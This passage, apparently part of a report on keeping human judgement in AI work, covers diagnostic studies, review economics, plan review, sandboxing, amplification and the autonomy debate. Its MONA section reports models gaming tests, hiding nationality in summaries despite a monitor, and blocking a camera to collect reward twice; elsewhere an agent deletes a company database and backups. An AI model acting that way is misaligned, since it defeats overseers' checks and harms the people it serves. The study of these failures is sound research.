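A later study combined people and AI differently and found that they clearly complemented each other. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, researchers analysed more than 40,000 diagnoses that people and AI systems had made for over 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that contained both were more accurate than medical professionals or AI systems alone. Diagnoses improved when one AI model was added to a group of people, and also when a person was added to a group of AI models, because people and AI make systematically different errors, which can cancel out.

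This doesn't contradict the earlier result. A single doctor who looks at an AI's answer and decides whether to keep it is hard to compare with a group whose members each contribute a diagnosis. A small calculation shows why the second arrangement can do better. Keep the AI that is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and let its answer stand unless two doctors, working separately, both reach the opposite one. Each doctor is right 80% of the time, and nobody's errors are related. The doctors then correct

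10 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 6.4

errors and spoil

90 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 3.6

good answers. The result is 92.8, although either doctor, by always insisting, would have brought it down to 80. Requiring them to agree eliminates most of the mistaken overrulings.

Even this rule stops working as the AI improves. With an AI that is right in 95 of 100 cases, the same two doctors correct 3.2 errors and spoil 3.8 good answers. Each doctor would have to be right more than 81% of the time for the rule to help, and more than 91% if the AI reached 99%. Real diagnoses have many possible answers, so two mistaken doctors will agree on the same wrong one less often, which favours the rule. But doctors also tend to find the same cases difficult, which counts against it. The rule also takes two doctors' time per case and requires them to commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's answer.

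### Doctors against the AI

The most striking comparisons between people and AI come from medicine, but most of them test one against the other. On 22 October 2026 Science published a study of the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which organises AI models into a simulated panel of clinical experts. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), it first decides what to ask about the patient's history and examination, then orders tests, considers the results and orders more if needed. Earlier medical models typically received all the information at once.

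Microsoft tested it on simulated patients. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, the results were as follows:

| | MAI-DxO | Physicians with reference materials | Physicians without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from The New England Journal of Medicine | 83% | 36% | 22% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% | – |

The physicians in Microsoft's study were generalists who worked alone, whereas a patient with one of the complex illnesses would usually see specialists or a team. A simulation also does not show whether anybody would have received better treatment. Even so, a gap of 47 percentage points is large, and the lead on ordinary emergency cases is harder to explain by the choice of doctors.

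These scores put only loose limits on what a physician and the system could achieve together. On the complex cases, the system got about 17 in 100 wrong. The pair could reach at most 83% if the physician could solve none of those, 100% if the physician could solve all of them, and about 89% if their errors were unrelated, since the physician would then solve about six of the 17. Even if the physician corrected all six, the pair would beat the system alone only if the physician spoiled fewer than about six of its 83 correct answers, or 7%. That takes great restraint from someone whose own diagnosis is wrong in nearly two cases out of three. On the emergency cases, the same calculation gives a limit of about 12%.

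Another AI may also be able to supply the second opinion. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the study, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 alone solved 78.9% of the complex cases, about four points fewer than with Microsoft's simulated panel, in which one model plays several roles. The newer GPT-5.5 solved 72% alone and nearly 87% with the panel. On the emergency cases, GPT-5.5 scored about 85% either way. The panel therefore helped most on the hard cases, and a hospital that wanted a check on its AI could try one before adding a person. But roles played by the same model are likely to share its blind spots.

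An earlier study, published in Science in April 2026, used records of real patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes how researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave emergency cases to an OpenAI model and graded its diagnoses at three moments, from the patient's arrival in the emergency department to admission. The model, o1, dates from 2024 and is far behind current models, but it matched and often outperformed doctors. epocrates' summary for clinicians, *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), recommends treating such models as an aid to doctors until researchers have tested them on new patients. That is a safety precaution. The study compared the model with doctors, so it gives no evidence that doctors improve the model's answers.

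In Microsoft's next study, at Beth Israel, consenting patients will receive their normal care and also talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the physicians'. Like the earlier work, the study will not settle whether physicians and the system together outperform the system alone. But because the physicians form their opinions independently, the data should show how often they are right when the system is wrong, which can't be worked out from the overall scores.

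### Doctors with the AI

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 American doctors to work through written cases using their usual references, either with or without OpenAI's GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the AI and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who did not have it.

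The doctors had access to a model that diagnosed better than they did, but it barely improved their performance. They may have held on to their own opinions, or they may have written less useful prompts than the researchers did when testing the model alone. Training could fix the second problem. The trial was small, and newer models may be easier to use well, but the result is a reason not to assume that a doctor with an AI will do at least as well as the AI alone.

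Even more of an AI's ability can be lost when members of the public use it. Bean and colleagues tested this in a randomised study of 1,298 people in Britain, published in Nature Medicine in 2026. The language models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the full text of a medical scenario. People who consulted the same models about the same scenarios did so in less than 35% of cases, no better than people who used whatever source they liked. Users often left out details that the model needed. The user acts as the sensor in this feedback loop, controlling what the AI learns about the case, so these omissions can make its answer worse. A system that asks good questions, as MAI-DxO is meant to, might avoid some of this loss.

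Breast cancer screening provides better results from real patients. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial of nearly 106,000 women, an AI gave risk scores to the mammograms of half the women. One radiologist then read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI's marks to help them. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening with the AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the normal system. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, and false alarms hardly increased.

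The AI in this trial gave radiologists an opinion and also decided where they should spend their time, a division of labour of which Vaccaro and colleagues found few examples. The trial shows that radiologists do better with this AI. But it had no group of women for whom the AI alone decided, so it cannot show whether adding radiologists improves on the AI. The reason for the omission is ethical, since few hospitals would let an AI dismiss or recall women on its own just to complete a comparison.

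Google tested a conversational system, AMIE, in a primary care clinic, where it took the medical histories of 98 patients by chat while physicians watched every conversation live. Schaekermann (2026) announced the results in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. The physicians never had to stop a conversation on the safety grounds set beforehand, but they corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026).

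There were no safety stops in 98 conversations, which is encouraging but still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the physicians' additions improved anyone's care. It also took place at only one hospital, with funding from Google's parent company. It supports the narrower conclusion that a doctor watching this system would seldom have needed to intervene. That makes the supervision look successful, but it also raises the question of whether supervision is worth a physician's full attention.

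### Chess teams

Chess was once the favourite example of people and machines doing better together than either could alone. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The following year he played a match in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005 an online tournament allowed any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited the amateurs' method, saying they were better at getting their computers to examine the right positions and at choosing between the machines' suggestions.

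Chess engines in 2005 still misjudged some long-term plans, and a person could recognise and correct those errors. Today's engines rarely make an error that a person can see, and a player who overrules one on instinct will usually make the position worse. In correspondence chess, whose rules allow engines, most games between leading players now end in draws. Organisers have held few controlled matches between teams and engines alone, so nobody can say exactly when the teams lost their advantage, but p evidently rose faster than people's ability to choose when to overrule the engine.

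Medicine may not follow the same course, because a diagnostic system, unlike a chess engine, doesn't have all the relevant information. A doctor may notice that a patient is frightened of a relative in the room, or know that the local laboratory has been returning faulty results. Such information helps the doctor decide when to overrule the AI, whatever its average accuracy. But this advantage can shrink, because the AI can allow for the faulty results once the doctor reports them, and systems that question patients themselves will collect some of the information that patients used to give only to doctors.

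### Rare failures, values and responsibility

Accuracy counts every error equally, even though some errors harm patients far more than others. Vaccaro and colleagues note that including people who lower average performance may be worthwhile if they prevent rare but very damaging errors. In the earlier example, the doctor lowers the AI's score from 90 to 87 by correcting five errors and spoiling eight correct answers. Suppose that nine of the AI's ten errors do one unit of harm each and the tenth, a missed heart attack, does 100, so the AI alone causes 109 units of harm. If the doctor's five corrections include the heart attack, five minor errors remain, and the eight spoiled answers, at one unit each, bring the total to 13. If the doctor corrects only minor errors, the total rises to 112.

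The argument from rare failures depends on people catching grave errors specifically, which average scores don't measure. Direct evidence is slow to collect. If an AI makes a grave error once in 1,000 cases, researchers need about 10,000 cases to see ten, and a study of 98 patients will probably include none. Planting errors, as Anthropic did with its testers, is quicker, although planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Until someone has run such a test for a given task, the claim that a person might catch a grave error is a hypothesis, and automation bias is some reason to doubt it.

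Other decisions have no correct answer to score. An AI may estimate more accurately than any surgeon that an operation gives an 80-year-old a 70% chance of living several more years and a 10% chance of dying within the week, but whether to accept that risk depends on what the patient wants from those years. The patient sets the reference, and would still have to make that choice even if the AI were more accurate. This is a strong reason to ask the patient, but a weaker one to have a doctor check every diagnosis, unless the doctor helps the patient understand the choice or notices that the AI has assumed the wrong goal.

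People also want somebody who can explain a decision, apologise for it, and lose a licence or pay damages if they were careless. An AI can produce an explanation, but it cannot lose a licence or pay damages. However, a person can be held responsible without improving the system's performance. The operator of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe did not prevent the death, but she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against the company.

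A doctor who approves an AI's diagnoses could be in a similar position, blamed for errors that few doctors would have caught. The threat of blame may make the doctor more careful, but it may also make them overrule the AI more often "to be safe", even when it is right. A hospital that chose the AI and can count its errors across thousands of patients is often better placed to take responsibility for them than a doctor who saw only one patient.

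## Designs that keep human judgement in the work

Designers have options between having a person check every decision, as when a doctor checks every diagnosis, and letting an AI work alone. They can ask for human judgement only on risky actions, on a plan before work begins, on the limits an agent must keep to, or during training.

| Design | What the person contributes | How often | Where it breaks |
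|---|---|---|---|
| Selective escalation | A yes or no on a risky action | When the estimated risk is high enough | The system classes a dangerous action as routine |
| Plan review | A judgement of the aim and the method | Once per task | The plan hides a guess, or the agent departs from it |
| Limits with undo | Rules, and a decision to reverse | Beforehand, and after trouble | The limits leave a gap, or the undo fails |
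| Review of logs | Feedback on a sample of past work | Every week or so | The feedback doesn't change the system |
| Close steering | Choices between possible continuations | Every few sentences | The person is slow, and others can automate the choices |
| Iterated amplification | Splitting hard questions and combining the answers | During training | The question doesn't split, or errors accumulate |
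| Foresight-based rewards | A forecast of whether a step will help | During training | The overseer misjudges the step |

### When to ask a person

It makes sense to ask a person about an action if the harm they are likely to prevent is greater than the cost of asking:

p · L · r > c

Here p is the chance that the action is harmful, L is the loss if it is, r is the chance that the reviewer catches it, and c is the cost of the review, including any delay.

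Suppose one command in 1,000 is harmful and each harmful command costs the company $10,000. A reviewer who catches half of the harmful commands saves an average of $5 per review. One who catches 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, saves $1.36. If each review costs $2, only the first reviewer saves more than the review costs.

The rule leaves out the cost of blocking harmless commands. If the better reviewer blocks 2% of them, losing $100 of work each time, the benefit of a check falls from $5 to about $3.

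The catch rate r also depends on how often the company asks for a review. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a proposal for software built around AI agents, warns that reviews can get worse when requests are too frequent or reviewers are short of time. Suppose a company's agents take 1,000 actions a day, of which 100 are risky and 900 are routine. One in 100 risky actions is harmful, as is one in 10,000 routine ones. If each harmful action costs $10,000, the expected loss is $10,900 a day. A reviewer who sees only the risky actions and catches half of the harmful ones saves an expected $5,000 a day, and the reviewing costs $200. If the same person has to review everything and the catch rate drops to 5%, the expected saving falls to $545 a day and the cost of reviewing rises to $2,000.

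Escalation is weak because something has to recognise the risk before a person sees the action. If a filter flags 80% of harmful actions and the reviewer catches half of those, together they stop 40%. Even a perfect reviewer could not stop more than 80%. People can add most where the filter lacks information, but the filter may not detect that anything is missing. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database was trying to fix a credentials problem. If a designer had relied on the agent's own estimate of risk, the agent might well have rated the deletion as routine.

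Fixed triggers avoid some of this. A company can require approval for every deletion outside a test area, regardless of the risk the agent estimates. *Agent-Native Applications* also describes reviews that the coordinating software starts when it detects unusual behaviour or rising costs across a whole workflow. These reviews can reveal problems that wouldn't be visible in any single action.

Checking a random sample of unflagged actions would show how much the filter misses, but this is slow when harm is rare. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 unflagged actions is harmful, a reviewer who never makes a mistake would have to check about 3,000 of them and find none harmful, which would cost $6,000 at $2 per check.

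### How much review a workflow needs

Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, proposes a way to spread limited review across different kinds of task. Let σ be the share of a task that the agent gets right before anyone corrects it. The amount of work the agent does under review should then be proportional to

σ · √(σ(1 − σ))

This is highest when the agent is right 75% of the time. It falls to about a third of that peak at 25% accuracy and to 30% of the peak at 99%. The reasoning is that a reviewer of a weak agent has to redo most of the work, while a reviewer of a very strong one rarely finds an error.

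The exact peak depends on an assumed cost formula, and the model counts all errors equally. Suppose an agent is right 99% of the time at a task where an error costs $10,000, and 75% of the time at one where an error costs $10. The expected loss per action is $100 for the first task and $2.50 for the second, but the formula gives the second more than three times the weight. It is therefore a poor guide to when the agent should escalate, unless errors are about equally serious.

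A second formula in the paper is more useful, because it shows when review cannot deliver the required quality at all. If reviewers check a share k of the agent's outputs and catch a share r of the errors in them, the final quality is

σ + (1 − σ) · r · k

In Azevedo's example, the agent is right 55% of the time, reviewers catch 65% of the errors in the outputs they check, and the company needs 80% of outputs to be right. Reviewers have to check at least 85% of outputs to reach that target. If the agent were right 75% of the time, they would need to check only 31%. But if reviewers caught only 13.6% of errors and the agent were right 55% of the time, checking everything would bring the share of correct outputs to only 61%, so the company would need a better agent, better reviewers or an easier task.

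Review can also hide how weak an agent is, which Azevedo calls masking. Suppose the agent gets two-thirds of its work right and the reviewer fixes 70% of the errors. Customers see work that is 90% right. A manager who looks only at that figure may decide that the agent no longer needs a reviewer, and quality would then drop to 67%. Managers can avoid this mistake by recording how good the work was both before and after correction, and using the first figure to decide how much freedom the agent gets.

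Azevedo also estimates how long a workflow can run before a person has to intervene, by dividing the spare quality by the rate at which quality declines. In a partly realistic software workflow of 2,400 items, the best achievable quality was about 86% and the company required 75%. Subtracting 4.6 points for the complexity of the work left 6.4 points to spare. With a decline of 1.2 points per period, a person would have to intervene after about 5.3 periods.

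These figures come from simulations that share the theory's assumptions, and even there the time formula overestimated by about 20%. The model also assumes that reviewers' catch rate stays constant, but Anthropic's testers caught less as sessions went on. Azevedo acknowledges that the main experiments do not compare the method with strong alternatives. For now, the method is better for identifying impossible quality targets than for planning a reviewer's schedule.

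### Reviewing a plan instead of each step

Participants in Yan's study spent eight seconds on each permission prompt, so 100 prompts would take about 13 minutes. A reviewer could spend that time on one plan for the whole task. Users do seem more willing to disagree with plans than with prompts, since Claude Code users reject 39% of plans. But the rate varies between systems. Engineers approved 82% of the plans that the coding system HULA successfully generated, according to *Waypoint* (2026), which proposes a design for reviewing and authorising an agent's plans. HULA lists its planned changes file by file and can't start coding until an engineer approves the plan.

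*Waypoint* also cites evidence that reviewing a plausible plan can increase misplaced trust. An ordinary list of steps shows what the agent intends to do but not which steps rest on guesses. "Delete the old name column" reads the same whether the agent has searched the invoicing software for uses of that column or assumed there are none. *Waypoint* therefore recommends that plans include the agent's assumptions, the sources of its information, its decisions and the criteria for accepting the result. A reviewer who knows about the invoicing software can correct one assumption without rewriting the plan.

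Plan review can't catch a danger that arises only later. If a third of an agent's harmful steps appear in its plans, even a perfect reviewer of plans prevents only a third of the harm. The agent may also depart from the plan the person approved. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) distinguishes choosing an unsuitable way to plan from failing to keep to the chosen way during the work. *From Plan to Action* (2026) tests coding agents under eight arrangements, including removing the plan, reordering its steps and repeating it periodically as a reminder.

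A company can also bring the person back when a plan turns out to be incomplete. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a workflow in which an agent looks for ambiguities before carrying out a plan. If a choice with serious consequences is still open, the agent asks the user before doing any work that depends on that choice. It reviews its results whenever it has carried out a plan, made ten tool calls or worked for five minutes. Before reporting, it also reviews any tool failures and important changes to the plan.

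Asking the user only about serious choices takes little of their time, and each question concerns something they probably know. But the agent decides which choices are serious enough to ask about, which is also the weakness of escalation. A separate record of the commands that ran would let the user check the agent's account of its own changes.

### Limits set in advance, with undo

A person can also decide beforehand what an agent may do and let it work freely within those limits. *Agent-Native Applications* calls the permitted area a declared envelope. Human reviewers get tired, but software enforces the limits the same way on the 500th command as on the first.

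Anthropic describes sandboxing, in which tools run in an isolated area, as safe but "high-maintenance", because somebody has to configure each new capability. A developer who keeps running into the sandbox's limits may remove them altogether.

Undo lowers the loss L in the escalation rule. Suppose a company can restore its data after 95% of harmful commands, at a cost of $200 each time, and loses the full $10,000 after the rest. The expected loss per harmful command is then

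0.95 × $200 + 0.05 × $10,000 = $690

A reviewer who catches half of the harmful commands now saves only 35 cents per check, so the $2 review is no longer worth the money. Restoring the data is buffering in Ashby's sense, because the same response works for many different mistakes.

The calculation assumes that the agent can't damage the tools needed to undo its work. PocketOS, for example, lost its backups along with its database. Somebody also has to notice the fault before the last good backup expires, and restoring a backup can't undo the leak if the agent has sent a password to an outsider.

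Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, propose a rule they call justified delegation. A company should let an agent do more only where the company has evidence that it can trace the agent's actions, limit its authority, detect failures, recover safely and keep suitable human control. In one stage between giving advice and acting directly, the agent takes reversible actions with approval.

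They offer this as a heuristic and do not test it, but their review of research up to August 2026 supports the emphasis on recovery. They found more convincing evidence that agents can act in more places than that agents recover from mistakes or that anyone can independently verify agents' work. A company can gather some evidence about recovery itself by damaging a copy of its data and timing how long staff take to notice and restore it.

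### Three months of reading logs

Many designs leave people to read records of what an AI has already done. In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants had 20 minutes to check how an AI had graded 82 test answers, about 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

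In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) then studied people who did such work as part of their jobs. Eight tutors on a university statistics course oversaw an AI assistant that 159 students used for weekly exercises. Each tutor read anonymised chats and gave feedback on at least five a week. The assistant had 2,493 interactions with students over the term, too many for the tutors to follow live.

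The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires. From the ninth week, the tutors had a new interface with several additions:

- a filter for choosing chats, for example by length
- a way to save chats for later
- a page for sharing and discussing chats with other tutors
- an inbox with comments on their own feedback
- a way to send messages to students

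The researchers also used the tutors' earlier feedback to revise the assistant's instructions once, telling it to keep explanations of context short and give away less in its hints.

The tutors most liked the filter, which let them concentrate on interesting chats, and the sharing page, which gave them a sense of community. They had already been sharing anonymised chats through private channels. In the questionnaires, all but one tutor reported more mastery of the task after the changes. But the tutors still found the work repetitive and did not know whether their feedback made any difference. Despite what they had said about the sharing page, seven of the eight rated the work as equally or less sociable than before.

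For the first two months, nothing the tutors wrote changed the assistant, so the feedback loop was open, and the researchers closed it once. Faas and colleagues argue that a better interface cannot make up for an open loop, because the tutors were largely right to doubt their influence.

The loop also lacked an agreed reference, because tutors disagreed about how much the assistant should help. One noticed a problem in one chat and the opposite problem in another. An interface can show reviewers where they disagree, but somebody has to decide what the assistant should do, or the decision falls to whichever tutor opens the chat.

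The study examined the tutors' experience of the work, so it does not show whether they caught more of the assistant's mistakes with the new interface. It had no comparison group, and the tutors used the interface for only about three weeks. Its evidence is strongest on why capable people lose interest in oversight. Some tutors enjoyed learning from the assistant's answers, but Faas and colleagues warn that designing for this could make reviewers' judgement less independent of the system they review.

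### Steering a model closely

*Cyborgism* (2023), by NicholasKees and Janus, proposes involving a person in almost every step of an AI's thinking, to speed up AI safety research without building autonomous agents to do it.

They wanted to use base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions or pursue goals. They call such a model a simulator because it can continue many kinds of text in many voices. It also wanders off the subject, which is a fault in an assistant but useful to someone looking for unexpected ideas. The person is meant to be "the only one steering".

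Their main example is Loom, an interface that shows text as a branching tree. The model writes several continuations from one point, and the user picks one, goes back to an earlier branch or asks for more. Choosing among eight continuations at 20 points can pass on up to 60 bits of information, while approving or rejecting the finished text passes on at most one. By this measure, the user has far more influence than someone who answers a permission prompt. The user also sees a bad line of thought before the model has built on it.

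If all eight continuations share a mistaken assumption, choosing the best one doesn't remove it, though the user can write a correction. Reading eight continuations also takes about eight times as long as reading one, which may be worthwhile for a research idea but not for thousands of routine commands.

NicholasKees and Janus themselves had serious doubts about the method. Most of the evidence that it works was anecdotal, and even a real improvement might be too small to matter. They also expected that making the model more useful would tend to make it more like an agent. A missile becomes more accurate if designers let it steer itself. Similarly, someone trying to save time would be tempted to use a record of a person's choices in Loom to train a model to make those choices.

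They worried most that the same tools would help people who make AI more powerful. They suggested avoiding public demonstrations and restricting access, but recognised that these barriers would probably weaken as the tools became more successful.

The proposal also relied on the premise, defensible in 2023, that language models were poor at long tasks and needed a person to keep them on course. AI agents now complete many long tasks on their own, so that premise no longer holds and the economic case against a tool that needs constant steering is stronger.

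### Building hard judgements from easier ones

Human judgement can also shape an AI during training, before it works alone. Some tasks are too complicated for a person to judge directly. For these, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, which builds a training signal from solutions to easier problems.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a design with two repeating steps. In the first, called Amp(M), a person answers a question with help from a model M. In the second, developers train M to imitate Amp(M). The person can then use the improved model to answer harder questions in the next round.

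Suppose someone has to decide whether a company can safely delete a database column. They ask the model which programs read the column, whether any reports depend on it, whether the backup works and whether the law requires the company to keep the data, then combine the four answers into a decision. After training, the model can answer questions of that difficulty by itself, so the next person can ask it four of them as parts of a larger question, such as whether to retire the whole database. If every question splits into four, an answer after three rounds draws on the answers to 64 simple questions.

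Mistakes can accumulate in the same way. That answer involves 85 smaller answers, counting the combinations. If each is right 98% of the time, independently of the others, and any mistake spoils the result, the final answer is right only 18% of the time. To do better, people would have to notice inconsistencies or ask overlapping questions.

Christiano and colleagues found that the method could efficiently learn complex behaviour in algorithmic tasks without an external reward. Such tasks split into well-defined parts, but it is much less clear that moral or political questions do. Human involvement can also shrink. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* notes that developers need not always use a real person to compute Amp(M), and adds a safeguard that uses Amp(M) to inspect the model whenever the training target changes.

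### Rewarding steps for their foreseeable use

Reinforcement learning trains an AI by rewarding what it does. If the reward doesn't quite match what the designers want, the AI may learn to collect it in a way they would not accept. Researchers call this reward hacking. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, tackles cases in which the hack takes several steps that each look harmless.

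Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the largest value of

reward now + expected later rewards

MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, replaces the later rewards with an overseer's forecast:

reward now + overseer's approval

The overseer approves a step if it seems likely to help later, without seeing what it leads to. The AI can therefore still learn to plan ahead, but training favours only plans whose value the overseer can foresee.

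For example, suppose an AI writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The overseer gives any correct tests a score of 1, and the program later earns 1 if the tests are easy or 0.6 if they are thorough. Ordinary training favours easy tests because they bring the total score to 2 rather than 1.6. Under MONA, only the overseer's score counts towards the test-writing step, and it is 1 either way, so the AI has no incentive to make the tests easy. It also has no incentive to make them thorough unless the overseer rewards thoroughness.

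Farquhar and colleagues ran an experiment much like this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but too simple. Its programs passed these tests and earned high rewards, but did badly on better tests the researchers had withheld. The model trained with MONA earned lower rewards but wrote better programs.

In a second experiment, the model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided on each one from its summary. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model encoded nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English applicant with suspicion. When the researchers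 swapped the nationalities, the model's score fell sharply. The model trained with MONA did not use nationality and scored about as well as is possible without it.

A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but the penalty seems to have had little effect. The ordinary model concealed the information even when the researchers once accidentally rewarded such mentions. The experiment shows that training can produce hidden reasoning, but it is weak evidence that the monitor caused it.

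The third experiment used a simple grid in which an AI was meant to push one of two blocks into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a block entering the hole. An AI trained to look far enough ahead obstructed the camera's view with one block, so that it could push both in and collect the reward twice. An AI trained with MONA pushed in only one, as intended, but did so less reliably when the researchers added errors to the overseer's forecasts. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the main result and began testing approval that a model learns to give.

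The approval has to come from an overseer who judges whether a step looks sensible, without using the outcome as proof. When Farquhar and colleagues instead scored each loan summary by having a fixed copy of the model make the decision and checking the result, the hidden signals returned, because a summary that secretly conveyed nationality led to better decisions.

This restriction can reduce performance. The loan model trained with MONA scored lower because it did not use information that would have helped, as its designers intended. But MONA can also rule out good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in a game where leading players at first took its move 37 for a blunder. An overseer who shared their view would not have approved the move. In theory, MONA can still do better than an expert if the approval reflects how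 well the expert would do from each position, and it can match ordinary training if the forecasts are perfect.

MONA doesn't prevent a hack that takes only one step, such as writing a program that contains the expected answers to the tests or telling a user what they want to hear. The AI can also still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step. Designers therefore need steps small enough for the overseer to judge, which may be difficult with a very capable AI.

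The experiments with Gemini used AI models to rate the tests and monitor the summaries, so they do not show how well people would supply the foresight. In January 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because developers could probably still detect and correct those systems' hacks. They intended it for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate reliably.

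## The dispute over full autonomy

Keeping a person involved usually makes an AI system slower, more expensive or less capable, so a company that leaves the person out may outcompete one that doesn't. The pseudonymous writer Gwern (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that this competitive pressure makes it unrealistic to keep AI safe by limiting it to giving advice.

### Why tools turn into agents

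Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, had suggested that even very capable AI could work as a tool. His example was Google Maps, which calculates and displays routes but leaves the choice to the driver. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result.

Gwern argues that people will prefer agents for economic reasons. Someone who wants to cross town would rather have a car that drives there than good directions. People also slow the process down, so by Amdahl's law, a firm gains more from removing them as AI gets faster. The firm may eventually accept an AI that makes worse decisions but makes them sooner or more cheaply.

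The other reason is that agents can learn more efficiently, because they can choose which data to study, how long to work on a question and which experiment to run next. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the exact degree, from 1 to 1,024, at which a material starts to fail. A system that chooses each test after seeing the last result can halve the range every time, so it needs only ten tests. If someone has to choose all the tests in advance, they must include 1,023 temperatures to guarantee an answer.

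Gwern adds that an agent can do anything a tool can, since it can always choose to only give advice. With enough experience to learn when acting helps, it should therefore do at least as well as the tool. Gwern still considers highly capable agents dangerous, but predicts that people will build them anyway.

However, more options help an agent only if it judges them by the right measure. Suppose advice is worth 5 to a company. The agent scores another action at 8, but its goal leaves something out, and the action would actually lose the company 100. The agent would take the action, whereas a tool could only recommend it.

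Most of the learning advantage is also compatible with human control. An AI can choose its own training examples without having access to anyone's bank account. In the laboratory, a person could run the ten tests one at a time as the AI requested them, which would take longer but wouldn't require more tests. Many designs lie between a system that only advises and one that nobody can stop, so showing that agents outperform tools does not show that the best agent works without people.

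The essay has held up well as a prediction. Many users of coding agents have switched off permission checks by choice. But competition doesn't always reward the fastest loop. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost the company more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Gwern finds this unsurprising, because no profitable firm in that business could afford many people in its loops. Still, the losses averaged about $9 million a minute, so a person who stopped the software ten minutes sooner would have saved about $90 million. A firm has much more reason to keep a person or an automatic stop if it expects to bear such losses itself than if other people would.

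### When people are the danger

People can also do harm that a machine would avoid. Waymo reports that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and if that holds up, insisting on human drivers would lead to more injuries. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) attributes a general version of this argument to Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and others. By her account, they argue that once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical.

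The value of human judgement in the loop depends on the intentions of the person who supplies it, and some people do harm on purpose. In October 2026 a hacker used AI agents to breach more than a hundred company websites, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Agents that refused the hacker's orders would have been safer but less under their user's control.

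People keep some power over an autonomous system, because someone still decides what it will refuse and whom it will obey. If a government replaces a thousand officials, some of them corrupt, with one automated system, it may eliminate a lot of bribery, but it also gives whoever configures the system influence over every case at once.

The officials might also have refused an abusive order. On the night of 9 November 1989, Harald Jäger, an East German officer at a Berlin border crossing, opened the gate to a growing crowd without orders. An automated gate would have stayed shut until someone changed its instructions.

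The argument that full autonomy would reduce human error is strongest where most people agree on what counts as a good result and can measure it, as with road crashes. It is much weaker where people disagree about what the system should do, because making the system more accurate does not settle whose goal it should serve.

### The case that risk rises with autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, make the best-known case against full autonomy. The researchers, who worked at the AI company Hugging Face, rank systems by how much of a program's behaviour the AI model controls:

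| Type of system | What the model controls | What people control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
| Router | When functions run | How they run |
| Tool call | How functions run | What functions run |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions run, when and how | What functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | All of these, and it can write and run new code | Nothing |

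They reviewed research, product marketing, industry surveys and news about agents, and considered how greater autonomy affects 14 values, including privacy, efficiency and safety. They judged that risks increase with autonomy for nine of these values, and that both risks and benefits increase for the other five. For example, an agent that works with less guidance can help its user more but may also replace an employee.

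Their most specific argument concerns the last step of the scale. At the first four levels, developers decide what code the agent can use, so they can block it from contacting outsiders, for instance. An agent that writes and runs its own code may create a security breach no developer foresaw. It may also combine individually safe steps into something harmful. People are likely to trust it too much if it is usually right.

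Mitchell and colleagues accept that autonomy has benefits, as in robots that defuse bombs, but find no clear benefit in making systems fully autonomous. They favour semi-autonomous systems, which keep some human control. They add that how well these systems work depends on how autonomous they are, how complex their tasks are and what the person does.

They also cite past nuclear false alarms. In 1980, American computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and staff discovered the mistake only by comparing different warning systems.

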